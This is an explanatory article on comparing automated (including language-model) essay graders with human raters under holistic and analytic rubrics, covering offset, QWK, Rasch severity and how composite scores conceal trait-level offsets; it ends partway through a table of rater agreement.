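# Automated and human essay scoring under holistic and analytic rubrics: agreement and offset by trait

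## Holistic scores, analytic scores and how raters are compared

Raters usually score student essays with a rubric, a written guide that describes what each score means. The two main formats are holistic scoring, in which a rater gives an essay one score for overall quality, and analytic scoring, in which a rater gives separate scores for named traits such as content, organisation and grammar. Computers have scored essays since the 1960s, when Ellis Page published results from a program named Project Essay Grade. Many of the newest automated graders are general language models that receive an essay with some instructions and return a score. A school or exam board considering an automated grader needs to know whether it ranks essays in the same order as human raters and whether it uses the score scale the same way, since a grader can rank every essay correctly and still score each one a point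 too low.

### One paragraph in two formats

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind a fourteen-year-old might write in a test:

> Our school should start at nine thirty. Teenagers dont fall asleep early even when they try, so the first lesson is wasted on people who is half asleep. My cousin school changed the time last year and less students was late. Some parents says they must leave for work before nine, but the library could open early for the ones who needs it.

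A holistic rater using a 1-to-6 scale weighs the paragraph's real argument against its careless grammar and gives it a single score of 4. An analytic rater might give content a 5, because the paragraph has a claim, a reason, an example and a reply to an objection. The same rater might give organisation a 4, because the points come in a sensible order but the paragraph ends abruptly, and language a 2, because there are seven errors in four sentences.

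Those trait scores average 3.67. This average is a composite score, a number computed from trait scores, and it depends on how the traits are weighted. If content counts twice, it rises to exactly 4. The holistic 4 came from one judgement of the whole essay. Haswell and Elliot's research bibliography on holistic scoring defines it as giving a single mark to a whole essay rather than marking its separate aspects. They add that raters must try to apply the scale consistently and that the final score must come from at least two independent ratings.

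Advocates of holistic scoring distinguish a holistic score from a composite of trait scores because, in their view, the parts of a text can combine into something better or worse than their sum. Singer and LeMahieu (2011) describe this view in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores* and compare the two kinds of score. Separate groups of teachers scored 257 middle-school papers on six-point scales, either holistically or for six traits. The composite averaged 2.81 and the holistic score 2.79, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the same teachers gave both kinds of score, the composite averaged about a tenth of a point higher (2.86 against 2.77 when they began with the holistic score, 3.11 against 3.00 when they began with the traits). The two scores were therefore close on average, but students care about their own results, and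 the averages don't show how often an individual paper would get the same score both ways.

A holistic score suits decisions that need one number, such as placing students in courses or applying a pass mark, and raters produce it faster, so it costs less. Analytic scores suit teaching. The student above can see from a 5, a 4 and a 2 that grammar needs the most work, which a single 4 would not show. Singer and LeMahieu cite a survey of the 50 US states in which 46 tested writing directly. Of these, 32 used holistic scores, 21 used analytic scores and seven used both. Some exams combine the two formats. Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), describes the TestDaF, a test of German for foreign learners, whose raters score global impression, treatment of the task and quality of language. The exam then averages the three scores and rounds the result to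 a level.

### Higher-order and lower-order traits

Researchers often sort traits into higher-order traits, which concern the text as a whole, and lower-order traits, which concern its words and sentences. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) class content, organisation and cohesion as higher-order, and language, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) as lower-order.

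The split comes from writing teachers. Mackiewicz and Thompson, in *The Global-Local Dualism in Writing Center Studies*, trace it to assessment practice in the early 1960s, when Braddock and colleagues recommended scoring ideas, supporting material and organisation separately from diction, sentence style, grammar and mechanics. Grammar and mechanics carried fewer points, but Braddock and colleagues still complained that raters let their impression of the grammar affect how they judged everything else. Writing centres, where university tutors help students with drafts, took up the split after Reigstad and McAndrew published a guide for tutors in 1984. Their higher-order concerns were thesis or focus, voice or tone, organisation, and development. Their lower-order concerns were anything the size of a sentence or smaller, including sentence structure, punctuation, usage and spelling.

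The guide covered the order of work in a tutoring session and did not address measurement. Bean explains in *Save Time by Making One-on-One Conferences as Efficient as Possible* that there is little point in correcting the commas in a paragraph the student needs to rethink. "Lower" therefore means "later" and does not imply that grammar is unimportant.

The groups overlap. Mackiewicz and Thompson quote a session in which a tutor offered "social structures" in place of a student's "ideologies", which changed the main point of the paper. They also cite work on second-language writers, whose trouble with vocabulary and grammar can be bad enough to hide the argument. A low content score on an ungrammatical essay is therefore not necessarily a rater's mistake, because the rater may have been unable to find the content. Cohesion depends a good deal on conjunctions and other linking words, and could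 reasonably go in either group. The grouping is useful for automated scoring only if machine errors follow the same division, which is an empirical question.

### Automated graders and the reference score

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) describes three kinds of automated grader. Feature-based graders compute hand-chosen measures, such as essay length, and combine them in a regression or classification model. Trained graders are neural networks, typically pretrained language models such as BERT, that learn from scored essays which properties of a text go with high marks. Prompted graders are general language models that score from instructions, sometimes with a few examples, without training on scored essays. Uto notes that trained graders still tend to agree with human raters better than prompted graders do when many scored essays are available.

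Both older kinds of grader learn from human scores, which anchors them to the human scale. For instance, an ordinary regression with a constant term has an average error of exactly zero on the essays it learned from. A prompted grader relies instead on the rubric's wording and what its general training taught it about what a 4 looks like, so there is more reason to expect its scores to be too high or too low on average.

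To check any grader, researchers need a human score to compare it with, the reference score. In many collections this is the mean or sum of two raters' marks, and in some an expert settles disagreements. Uto models the mark that rater *j* gives essay *i* as a true score plus random error:

$$X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Averaging two raters' scores cancels only part of their error, so the reference score still contains some. Uto simulated this by generating 1,000 true scores between 0 and 10 and giving two raters random errors with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect grader, which returned the true scores, reached a quadratic weighted kappa of .96 against the raters' average (the maximum is 1, and the formula follows below), while the two raters reached .90 with each other. With a standard deviation of 3, the figures fell to .80 and .48. A program that agrees with the reference better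 than two people agree with each other is therefore not necessarily a better rater than they are, because the averaged reference contains less random error than one person's scores.

The model assumes that raters' errors average out to zero. If all the raters behind a reference score are lenient, their average will be lenient too, and a machine that applies the rubric as written will look harsh.

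### Offset, correlation, exact agreement and QWK

Write *h* for the reference score of an essay, *m* for the machine's score and *n* for the number of essays. The offset is the average of machine score minus reference score:

$$\text{offset} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i)$$

Kucia and colleagues use the same formula under the name of bias. A negative offset means that the machine is harsher than the people. Exact agreement is the share of essays to which both give the identical score. Correlation, here Pearson's *r*, measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together:

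$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2\,\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

The bars mark averages. The formula subtracts each grader's average from that grader's scores, so lowering every machine score by one point does not change *r*.

Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, is the usual measure in research on automated scoring. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, start from the standard definition, which requires a table of how often each pair of scores occurs, and derive a simpler form that needs no table. For working by hand it amounts to this:

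$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (m_i-h_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_j (m_i-h_j)^2}$$

The numerator adds up the squared differences between the two scores of each essay. The denominator pairs every machine score with every reference score, regardless of essay, to give the disagreement expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Squaring makes a two-point miss count four times as much as a one-point miss.

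The table below has six essays on a scale from 1 to 6, with invented scores from three graders.

| Essay | Reference | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Standard deviation | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.58 |
| Offset | | 0 | −1 | 0 |
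| Correlation | | .90 | .90 | .89 |
| Exact agreement | | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| QWK | | .90 | .69 | .67 |

Grader B scores every essay one point lower than grader A. Their correlations with the reference are therefore identical, but A's offset is 0 and B's is −1. B's six squared differences from the reference (1, 0, 4, 1, 1, 1) add up to 8. Pairing every B score with every reference score gives 36 squared differences, which add up to 156, and a sixth of that is 26. B's QWK is 1 − 8/26, or .69. The same steps for A give 1 − 2/20, or .90, so the offset alone lowers QWK by about .2.

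With a pass mark of 4, four of these students pass on the reference scores and two pass on grader B's. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) gives the conventional reading of QWK, in which values below .2 are poor, .2 to .4 fair, .4 to .6 moderate, .6 to .8 substantial, and .8 or above almost perfect. By that reading, B's agreement with the reference is substantial, even though their scores differ on five of the six essays. QWK is also sensitive to the spread of the scores and how the scale is set up, according to the same paper, which is another reason to treat the labels with caution.

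Grader C has no offset and a correlation of .89, but its QWK is slightly lower than B's because its scores run only from 3 to 5, while the reference scores run from 2 to 6. The offset and the standard deviations show which grader was too harsh and which was too cautious, which can't be determined from the two QWK values alone.

Real raters show the same pattern. In the Council of Europe chapter's TestDaF data, raters 13 and 16 gave the same level to 60% of the essays they shared, with a correlation of .84. Raters 13 and 03 also ranked their 21 shared essays fairly similarly, but gave the same level to only 24% of them. Eckes calls agreement on order "consistency" and agreement on the score itself "consensus", and warns that researchers often treat measures of one as if they measured the other.

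Automated graders can differ greatly in the average scores they give. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models score 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which adds five trait scores into a composite between 0 and 1,000. All twelve correlated with the human totals at between .47 and .56. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (*r* = .50) scored on average 30 points above the human reference, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*r* = .53) scored 189 points below it. Their correlations would give a school almost no basis for choosing between them, yet the choice would change its average mark by 219 points. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that do not identify their raters, so each model's exact offset from the human reference is uncertain, but the difference between the two models does not depend on that reference.

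### Severity and the many-facet Rasch model

Three more terms describe how raters go wrong. Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than other raters or a reference. Halo is the influence of a rater's general impression on the separate trait scores. It is hard to measure because good writers tend to do well on several traits anyway. Score compression is the use of a narrower range of scores than the human raters', as with grader C.

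Comparing averages gives a fair measure of severity only when the raters score the same essays. In most exams each rater gets a share of the pile, and a low average may mean a harsh rater or a weak pile. The many-facet Rasch model is a way to pull these apart. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, write it as

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = B_n - D_i - C_j - F_k$$

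On the left is the natural logarithm of the odds that judge *j* gives examinee *n* a score of *k* on item *i*, rather than the next score down. For essays, the items are the traits. On the right:

- *B* is the ability of the examinee, or in essay scoring the quality of the essay.
- *D* is the difficulty of the trait, meaning how hard it is to earn high scores on it.
- *C* is the severity of the judge.
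- *F* is the height of the step from score *k* − 1 to score *k*, since moving from 5 to 6 may take more than moving from 3 to 4.

Essay quality, trait difficulty, judge severity and the step between adjacent scores are all measured in logits (log-odds units). If an essay has a quality of 1.0, the trait has a difficulty of 0.3 and the step is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.5 for a judge of severity 0. If the judge gives one of the two adjacent scores, the chance that it is the higher one is 62%. For a judge of severity 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 and the chance is 50%.

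Linacre and colleagues tried the model on a certifying exam for histotechnologists, laboratory staff who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen trained judges rated 287 candidates on 15 items, with three judges for each candidate, and the judges' severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits. In the model's estimates, one candidate with a raw total of 25 placed slightly above another with 33 (0.43 logits against 0.41), only because they had different judges. With a pass mark of 30 on raw scores, the first would have failed and the second passed.

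The model applies to machine raters with little change, but the zero point for severity needs to be chosen with care. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits nearly the same formula to ratings of text summaries, once for human raters and once for language models. Separate fits can rank the raters within each group by severity, but without a common zero they cannot alone show whether the machines are harsher than the people. Sunkavalli instead set the zero at the pooled human score, which makes a machine's severity closely related to its offset.

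The basic formula has one *C* for each judge, so it treats a harsh judge as equally harsh on every trait. A program that marks grammar a point too low and content about right would appear moderately harsh on both. Detecting an offset on a single trait requires a term for the combination of judge and trait. Linacre and colleagues give a version of the model in which the step heights differ for every pairing of judge and item, and the Council of Europe chapter covers methods for testing such interactions one by one.

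## How an overall score can conceal trait offsets

A school that sees only one score per essay may never learn that its automated grader scores one trait too high and another too low. How much the single score hides depends partly on whether it is composite or holistic.

### Offsets cancel in a composite score

Give each trait *k* a weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to 1. The machine's composite for essay *i* is the weighted sum of its trait scores $m_{ik}$, and the reference composite is the weighted sum of the human trait scores $h_{ik}$. Subtracting the second from the first and averaging over *n* essays gives

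$$\text{composite offset} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_k w_k\,(m_{ik}-h_{ik}) = \sum_k w_k b_k$$

where $b_k$ is the offset on trait *k*. The composite's offset is therefore the weighted average of the trait offsets, and offsets with opposite signs cancel.

Kucia and colleagues published figures that show this happening. They had Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, score DREsS, a collection of essays by learners of English, on three traits from 1 to 5. With a short prompt that gave only the trait names and the scale, the offset was +0.18 for content, −0.24 for organisation and −0.50 for language. With equal weights, the composite's offset is

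$$\frac{0.18-0.24-0.50}{3} = -0.19$$

The model scored content slightly too high and language half a point too low. A reader who saw only the overall offset of −0.19 would conclude that the model scored slightly low and would miss this difference between traits.

Changing the trait weights changes the composite offset, even when the model and essays stay the same. If content counts for 60% of the composite, organisation for 30% and language for 10%, the offset is only −0.01. If language counts for 60% and the other two traits for 20% each, it is −0.31. Two schools that weight the traits differently could therefore disagree about whether the grader is harsh.

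The cancellation helps a school that needs only the composite, but the trait scores remain offset. Suppose human raters would give a group of students a 3 for both content and language. If the offsets apply evenly across the scale, the model would give these students an average of 3.18 for content and 2.50 for language. A teacher reading those scores would tell them to work on their language, although human raters would score both traits the same.

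Offsets with the same sign don't cancel, but their average doesn't show how much they differ. On ELLIPSE, another collection of essays by English learners, the same model and short prompt had an average offset of −0.66 across six traits, but the offset was −0.12 for cohesion and −1.05 for conventions.

Errors also cancel across essays within a single trait, so an offset describes a grader's typical error only if most of the errors are in the same direction. The model's offset on DREsS content was only +0.18, but its scores were too high or too low by an average of 0.73 points. Scores that were too high therefore contributed about 0.46 points per essay to that average, and scores that were too low contributed about 0.28. On ELLIPSE grammar, the average error was 1.06 points and the offset was −1.04, so nearly all of the error came from scores that were too low.

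A trait's influence on the overall score also depends on how widely its scores vary, not just on its nominal weight. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, point out that when a test adds up item scores, stretching the scale of one item has the same effect as giving it more weight. The same is true of traits. In the human DREsS scores, content had the largest standard deviation (0.99, against 0.93 for organisation and 0.79 for language), so it did a lot to separate strong essays from weak ones. In Llama's scores, content had the smallest (0.70, against 0.76 for organisation and 0.72 for language). Even with equal nominal weights, content probably had less influence on the order of the machine's composites than on the order of the human ones, though the correlations between traits matter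 too.

### A holistic score has hidden weights

With a composite, the person who designs the rubric chooses the weights, and they are the same for the machine and the human raters. A holistic score comes with no stated weights. Suppose, as a first approximation, that human raters and the machine both arrive at their holistic scores by weighting the traits, with human weights *w* and machine weights *w′*. With *m* and *h* now standing for average trait scores, the holistic offset is $\sum w'm - \sum wh$. Adding and subtracting $\sum wm$ splits it into two parts:

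$$\text{holistic offset} = \sum_k w_k(m_k-h_k) + \sum_k (w'_k-w_k)\,m_k$$

The offset in the overall score has two parts. The first is the offset that a composite of the trait scores would have with the human weights. The second comes from the difference between the automated and human weights, and it can be positive or negative.

An offset on one trait can be hidden if the machine weights the traits differently from human raters. Suppose human raters give averages of 4.0 for content and 3.0 for language and weight them equally, for an average holistic score of 3.5. The machine gives the same average for content but 2.5 for language. If it weights content at two-thirds and language at one-third, its average holistic score is also 3.5. The lower language scores would reduce the average by 0.25 under equal weights, but the machine's heavier weighting of content raises it by 0.25, so the average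 holistic scores don't show the half-point offset on language.

An overall score can also show an offset when no trait has one. Suppose the machine's trait averages match the human averages, at 4.0 for content and 3.0 for the other trait, but human raters give content 70% of the weight while the machine weights both traits equally. The human holistic average is then 3.7 and the machine's is 3.5. The offset of −0.2 comes entirely from the weights, so a school that looked for a trait the machine marks too harshly would not find one.

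The amount of the overall offset due to weighting has no single value, even with perfect data, because it depends on how the offset is split. Applying the machine's weights to the trait offsets, and the weight differences to the human averages, changes both parts but not their total. In the first example, the parts become −0.17 and +0.17.

Real rubrics weight traits unequally, often without giving numbers. In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) had ten language models score Mandarin writing by American college students. For the holistic score, they told the models to put task completion first, followed by delivery and language use, in line with the official rubric. They gave no percentages, so the exact weights were left to each model, as they are to each human rater.

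Holistic scores may not behave like weighted sums at all. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, studied essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, to learn why the human and machine averages differed for some demographic groups. The e-rater engine scores an essay by adding up weighted features. The human raters seemed to use conditional rules instead, of the form "if the essay does this, it can't score above that".

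Under such rules, a trait offset affects some essays far more than others. Suppose a rubric averages content and language but caps the holistic score at 2 if language is below 2.5, and a machine applies it correctly except for scoring language half a point too low. An essay that deserves 4 for both traits gets 3.75 instead of 4. An essay that deserves 4 for content and 2.5 for language falls under the cap and gets 2 instead of 3.25. The average holistic offset therefore depends on how many essays have language scores just above the cutoff, so the trait offsets alone aren't enough to predict it.

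### Random errors shrink in a total

Combining traits also affects how well a grader appears to rank essays. Suppose each trait score is a true score plus a random error, and that the true scores and the errors have the same variance, $\sigma^2$. The correlation between one trait score and its true score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma^2}} = .71$$

Now average three traits. If all three reflect the same underlying quality and their errors are independent, the true part keeps its variance while the variance of the error falls to a third:

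$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma^2/3}} = .87$$

If a grader gives an essay a 2 for organisation, which is too low, and a 5 for content, which is too high, the two errors partly cancel in the composite. The composite looks better, even though the grader is no better at judging any single trait.

The gain depends on both assumptions. If the true scores on the three traits correlate at .6 instead of perfectly, the composite's correlation with its true value is .83. If they don't correlate at all, it stays at .71. Halo also reduces the gain, because averaging can't remove an error that raises or lowers all three scores together. If the true scores are identical but the errors correlate at .5, the composite's correlation with its true value is .77.

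Averaging trait scores doesn't reduce an offset that every trait shares. A grader that is half a point too harsh on all three traits is half a point too harsh on their average, however many essays it scores. Repeating the scoring doesn't help either. Sunkavalli had each model score every essay at least three times and found that averaging the repeats made a model's scores more stable but no more accurate.

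A composite score can agree with human raters better than any of its trait scores does, even while it conceals offsets on those traits. Higher agreement on the total is therefore not in itself evidence that a machine judges whole essays better than it judges grammar or organisation. The comparison is even less clear when the machine gives an overall score directly, because nobody knows whether it combines separate judgments to produce that score.

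### What an offset does to QWK

QWK mixes ranking, spread and offset into one number, but the mixture can be taken apart. Averaged over the essays, the squared differences in its numerator come to

$$\sigma_h^2+\sigma_m^2-2\,\text{cov}+\text{offset}^2$$

where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and machine scores, and cov is their covariance (the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations). In the denominator, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, the covariance is zero and that term drops out. Subtracting the ratio from 1 leaves

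$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_m^2+\text{offset}^2}$$

The offset appears only in the denominator of the QWK formula, where it is squared, so it has little effect unless it is large. Given the standard deviations, the offset and QWK, a reader can calculate the covariance and estimate what QWK would be without the offset.

For ELLIPSE grammar, Llama 3.1 70B with the short prompt had a QWK of .20 and an offset of −1.04. The standard deviations were 0.69 for the human scores and 0.54 for the model's. The denominator is 0.48 + 0.29 + 1.08, or 1.85, which makes 2 cov about 0.375. Without the offset,

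$$\text{QWK} = \frac{0.375}{0.48+0.29} = .49$$

For DREsS content, QWK was .39 and the offset +0.18, with standard deviations of 0.99 and 0.70. The denominator is 0.98 + 0.49 + 0.03, or 1.50, and 2 cov is about 0.587. Without the offset,

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{0.587}{0.98+0.49} = .40$$

These values are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures that Kucia and colleagues averaged over two subsets of each collection. But the difference between the two cases is far too large for rounding and averaging to explain. Removing the offset would more than double the QWK for grammar and barely change the QWK for content.

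The covariances also imply correlations of about .50 for grammar and .42 for content, so the model ranked essays somewhat better on grammar, even though its QWK was twice as high for content. This comparison is loose because the two traits come from different collections with different raters. The same pattern appears within DREsS, however, where the implied correlation is .56 for language and .42 for both content and organisation. The model ranked essays best on language, the trait where its offset was largest.

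For content, most of the disagreement is about which essays are better. With the offset removed, QWK is .40, and stretching the model's scores to match the human spread would raise it only to .42, which is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Adjusting the average or the spread can't remove the remaining disagreement, some of which may be random error in the human scores.

The offset on ELLIPSE grammar was so large that the model's raw scores estimated the human scores less accurately than giving every essay the human average would. That benchmark would have an average squared error of 0.48 (the variance of the human scores), compared with about 1.47 for the model. Without its offset, the model's error would be about 0.39, slightly better than the benchmark. Casabianca and colleagues' preferred measure of accuracy is based on a similar comparison, but it uses the raters' estimated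 true scores instead of their observed scores.

The same calculation can show why a change of prompt improved agreement. On ASAP 2.0, a collection of American school essays with one holistic score from 1 to 6, the model's QWK rose from .53 with a short prompt to .60 with the full rubric. The offset shrank from −0.39 to −0.05, and the standard deviation of the model's scores rose from 0.72 to 0.91, closer to the human 1.01. The implied correlation was about .6 with both prompts, so the rubric seems to have improved the model's use of the scale but not its ability to tell good essays from bad ones.

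### The Williamson criteria

How large an offset is acceptable? Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), proposed guidelines for using automated scores alongside human ones in high-stakes tests. All three worked at ETS, the company behind the GRE. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, give the numerical criteria as follows:

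- QWK between machine and human scores should be at least .70.
- Agreement between machine and human should be no more than .10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The standardised mean difference should be no more than .15 in either direction.

The standardised mean difference, or SMD, is the offset divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of scores:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{offset}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_h^2+\sigma_m^2)/2}}$$

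The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, which covers the automated scoring of the state's school tests, uses both QWK and SMD, along with exact agreement.

Casabianca and colleagues explain the .70 threshold as the point where automated scores account for roughly half of the variance in human scores, since .70 squared is .49. That reasoning applies to a correlation, and it applies to QWK only when the two sets of scores have the same average and spread.

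A separate limit on the average is necessary because QWK is a poor alarm for moderate offsets. Putting SMD into the earlier formula gives

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{\text{QWK without the offset}}{1+\text{SMD}^2/2}$$

An SMD of .15 would lower a QWK of .80 only to .79. The SMD could reach .53, more than three times the .15 limit, before QWK fell to .70. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, a grader could be half a point too harsh on every essay and still meet the first criterion, a QWK of at least .70.

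The table applies the criteria to Llama 3.1 70B. The offsets and QWKs come from Kucia and colleagues, and the other two columns are calculated from their rounded figures.

| Score | Offset | SMD (limit ±.15) | QWK (minimum .70) | QWK without offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE grammar, short prompt | −1.04 | −1.68 | .20 | .49 |
| DREsS language, short prompt | −0.50 | −0.66 | .46 | .56 |
| DREsS organisation, short prompt | −0.24 | −0.28 | .39 | .41 |
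| DREsS content, short prompt | +0.18 | +0.21 | .39 | .40 |
| DREsS composite, short prompt | −0.19 | −0.23 or further from zero | unknown | unknown |
| ASAP 2.0 holistic, short prompt | −0.39 | −0.44 | .53 | .59 |
| ASAP 2.0 holistic, full rubric | −0.05 | −0.05 | .60 | .60 |

All four traits fail both criteria. Grammar's SMD is eleven times the limit, while content's is slightly over it. The limit is strict on a five-point scale, where it allows an offset of about 0.09 for grammar and 0.13 for content, but a grader trained on human scores can meet it. In Casabianca and colleagues' data, ETS's c-rater averaged 1.42 on a picture-description task scored from 0 to 2, and the human rater whose scores it was trained on averaged 1.43, an SMD of about −.02.

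The DREsS composite fails on SMD as well, despite the cancellation. Its exact SMD depends on how strongly the traits correlate, but it must be −.23 or further from zero because the spread of an average can't exceed the average of the traits' spreads. The composite's QWK can't be calculated from the trait results. The .41 that Kucia and colleagues report for DREsS is the average of the three trait QWKs, and the composite's own QWK could well be higher because random errors average out.

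The holistic score with the full rubric is the only one in the table that meets the SMD threshold, but it does not meet the QWK threshold. Correcting the average would not help, because the offset is close to zero. The small SMD also does not show whether the model scores grammar lower than human raters do in those essays, and ASAP 2.0 has no trait scores to check this against.

The second criterion, on the gap between machine–human and human–human agreement, needs two human scores for each essay. Kucia and colleagues used a single reference score, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall in QWK is due to the machine. Trained raters can also fall short of the .70 threshold. In Jiao and colleagues' study, two certified raters gave holistic scores to 30 responses on each of four writing tasks, and their QWKs with each other were .68, .57, .68 and .87.

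Liu and colleagues called the choice of a QWK threshold "rather arbitrary" and used a more graduated scale for their own low-stakes science questions. Meeting a threshold doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with a QWK of .86 and an SMD of .01, which comfortably meets both criteria, but its automated scores estimated the raters' true scores with only 25% less squared error than giving every student the average.

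## How consistently human raters score under each format

The second Williamson criterion for evaluating machine scoring is based partly on how well human raters agree with each other. That agreement depends on whether the score is holistic, a composite or for a single trait.

### Holistic scores and composites

Lin and Xiao (2018), in *A Study on Rater Reliability Under Holistic and Analytic Scoring of CEPT Writing*, had 15 raters score 300 essays from a Chinese university's English placement test. Fourteen were postgraduates specialising in language testing and one was an English teacher. The raters gave every essay a holistic score on an 11-point scale and, after a five-day break, scored the same essays for task, grammar, mechanics, vocabulary and structure. Lin and Xiao combined the five trait scores into a composite.

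They analysed the results with generalizability theory, which splits the variance of the scores into a part that comes from differences between essays, a part that comes from some raters being harsher than others, and a remainder that includes raters' disagreements about particular essays. For *k* raters, the generalizability coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}+\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}/k}$$

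For one rater, this is 2.48/(2.48 + 0.60), or .80, for the holistic score and .82 for the composite. With two raters, the figures rise to .89 and .90. The formula leaves out severity, which doesn't affect the order of the essays. Severity does matter in an exam that uses the scores as they stand, and including it lowers the one-rater figures to .77 and .79.

Both formats would probably look less reliable in an ordinary class. Lin and Xiao picked 30 essays from each of ten score levels, so their sample had more very weak and very strong essays than usual. Raters find it easier to rank essays that differ a lot. If the variance between essays were half as large, the coefficient for the same holistic raters would be .67.

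The composite's small advantage in reliability took much more scoring time. Scoring the 300 essays took a day and a half holistically and eight and a half days analytically. Five holistic raters could score every essay in less total working time than one analytic rater, and by the same formula the reliability of their average would reach .95. Analytic scoring is worth the extra time if someone needs the trait scores, but adding holistic raters is a more efficient way to get a more reliable total.

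Lin and Xiao did not report the reliability of single traits, but the composite's reliability puts rough limits on it. If all five traits reflected the same quality and a rater's errors on them were independent, single traits with a reliability of only about .47 would produce a composite at .82. If a halo effect made the errors identical, each trait would also be at .82. The true value is probably somewhere in between, so the composite's higher reliability than the holistic score's does not show that raters agree better about traits than about overall quality.

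Raters differed in severity under both formats, with a standard deviation of 0.66 logits on the Rasch scale for holistic scoring and 0.62 for analytic scoring. Raters who were harsh under one format were usually harsh under the other, and the two sets of severities correlated at .77.

Lin and Xiao also tested each rater's severity on individual traits, after excluding five raters whose scoring was inconsistent. The other ten raters and five traits make 50 rater-trait pairs, and 31 of these (62%) showed significant bias. Lin and Xiao report the share as 0.21% because they divide by 15,000 interactions instead. Every rater with significant biases on both task and mechanics was harsh on one and lenient on the other. Some of this balancing comes from the method, which measures each bias relative to the rater's own overall severity. Even so, human raters clearly have trait offsets, and a composite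 score can hide them as it hides a machine's.

Lin and Xiao attribute 63% of all variance to the combination of essay and scoring method, and conclude that the two methods gave the same essay very different scores. This main result is hard to believe, because their figures imply a correlation of only about .19 between an essay's underlying holistic and composite scores, far lower than other studies find. Some essays may have been out of order in one of the two data files. That would weaken the correlation between an essay's two scores but not the one between a rater's severity under each method, which is the pattern here. We can't tell from the published figures whether this happened, but it would not affect the reliabilities within each format.

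Smaller studies differ on which format produces more consistent scores. In *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, Barkaoui (2007) had four teachers in Tunisia score 24 essays, first with a holistic scale and then with a multiple-trait one, and found higher agreement with the holistic scale. Two studies summarised in *Analyzing rater severity in a freshman composition course using many facet Rasch measurement* favour trait scoring. Park (2006) compared scoring methods on Korean high school students' essays and found the highest reliability when raters scored traits specific to the task. Shirazi (2019) had eight raters score essays from two English tests and found that novices were harsher than experienced raters with holistic scoring, but that the two groups gave similar scores on an analytic scale.

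### Two datasets that disagree about single traits

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, analysed ICNALE GRA, a collection of 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English. Eighty trained raters with varied first languages and occupations scored every essay, first holistically from 0 to 100 and then from 0 to 10 on ten traits. Bannò and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

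$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between raters who scored the same essay, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. As with QWK, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Differences in severity between raters lower the result.

Alpha was highest for the holistic score, at .297. It ranged from .252 to .278 for the four language traits (intelligibility, complexity, accuracy and fluency) and from .221 to .257 for the four content traits. It was lowest for the two traits that concern the writer's attitude, at .202 for willingness to communicate and .172 for involvement.

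These figures are low for trained raters, especially since the organisers had limited differences in severity. They told raters to keep their average between 45 and 55 for the holistic score and between 4 and 6 for each trait, according to *Evaluating the Accuracy of ChatGPT in Assessing Writing and Speaking* (Uchida, 2024). Raters therefore probably disagreed mostly about particular essays, or about how much of the scale to use.

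The data Jiao and colleagues used, from tasks in the AP Chinese exam, seem to show the opposite. The two human raters agreed better on task completion than on the holistic score on all four tasks. They also agreed better on delivery on all four, though by only .002 on the first story, and on language use on three.

The formula for removing an offset from QWK applies to two human raters as well as to a human and a machine. The table gives the QWK between the two raters and, in brackets, an estimate of what it would be if their mean scores were equal, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

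| Task | Holistic | Task completion | Delivery | Language use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | .68 (.78) | .72 (.73) | .69 (.72) | .83 (.84) |
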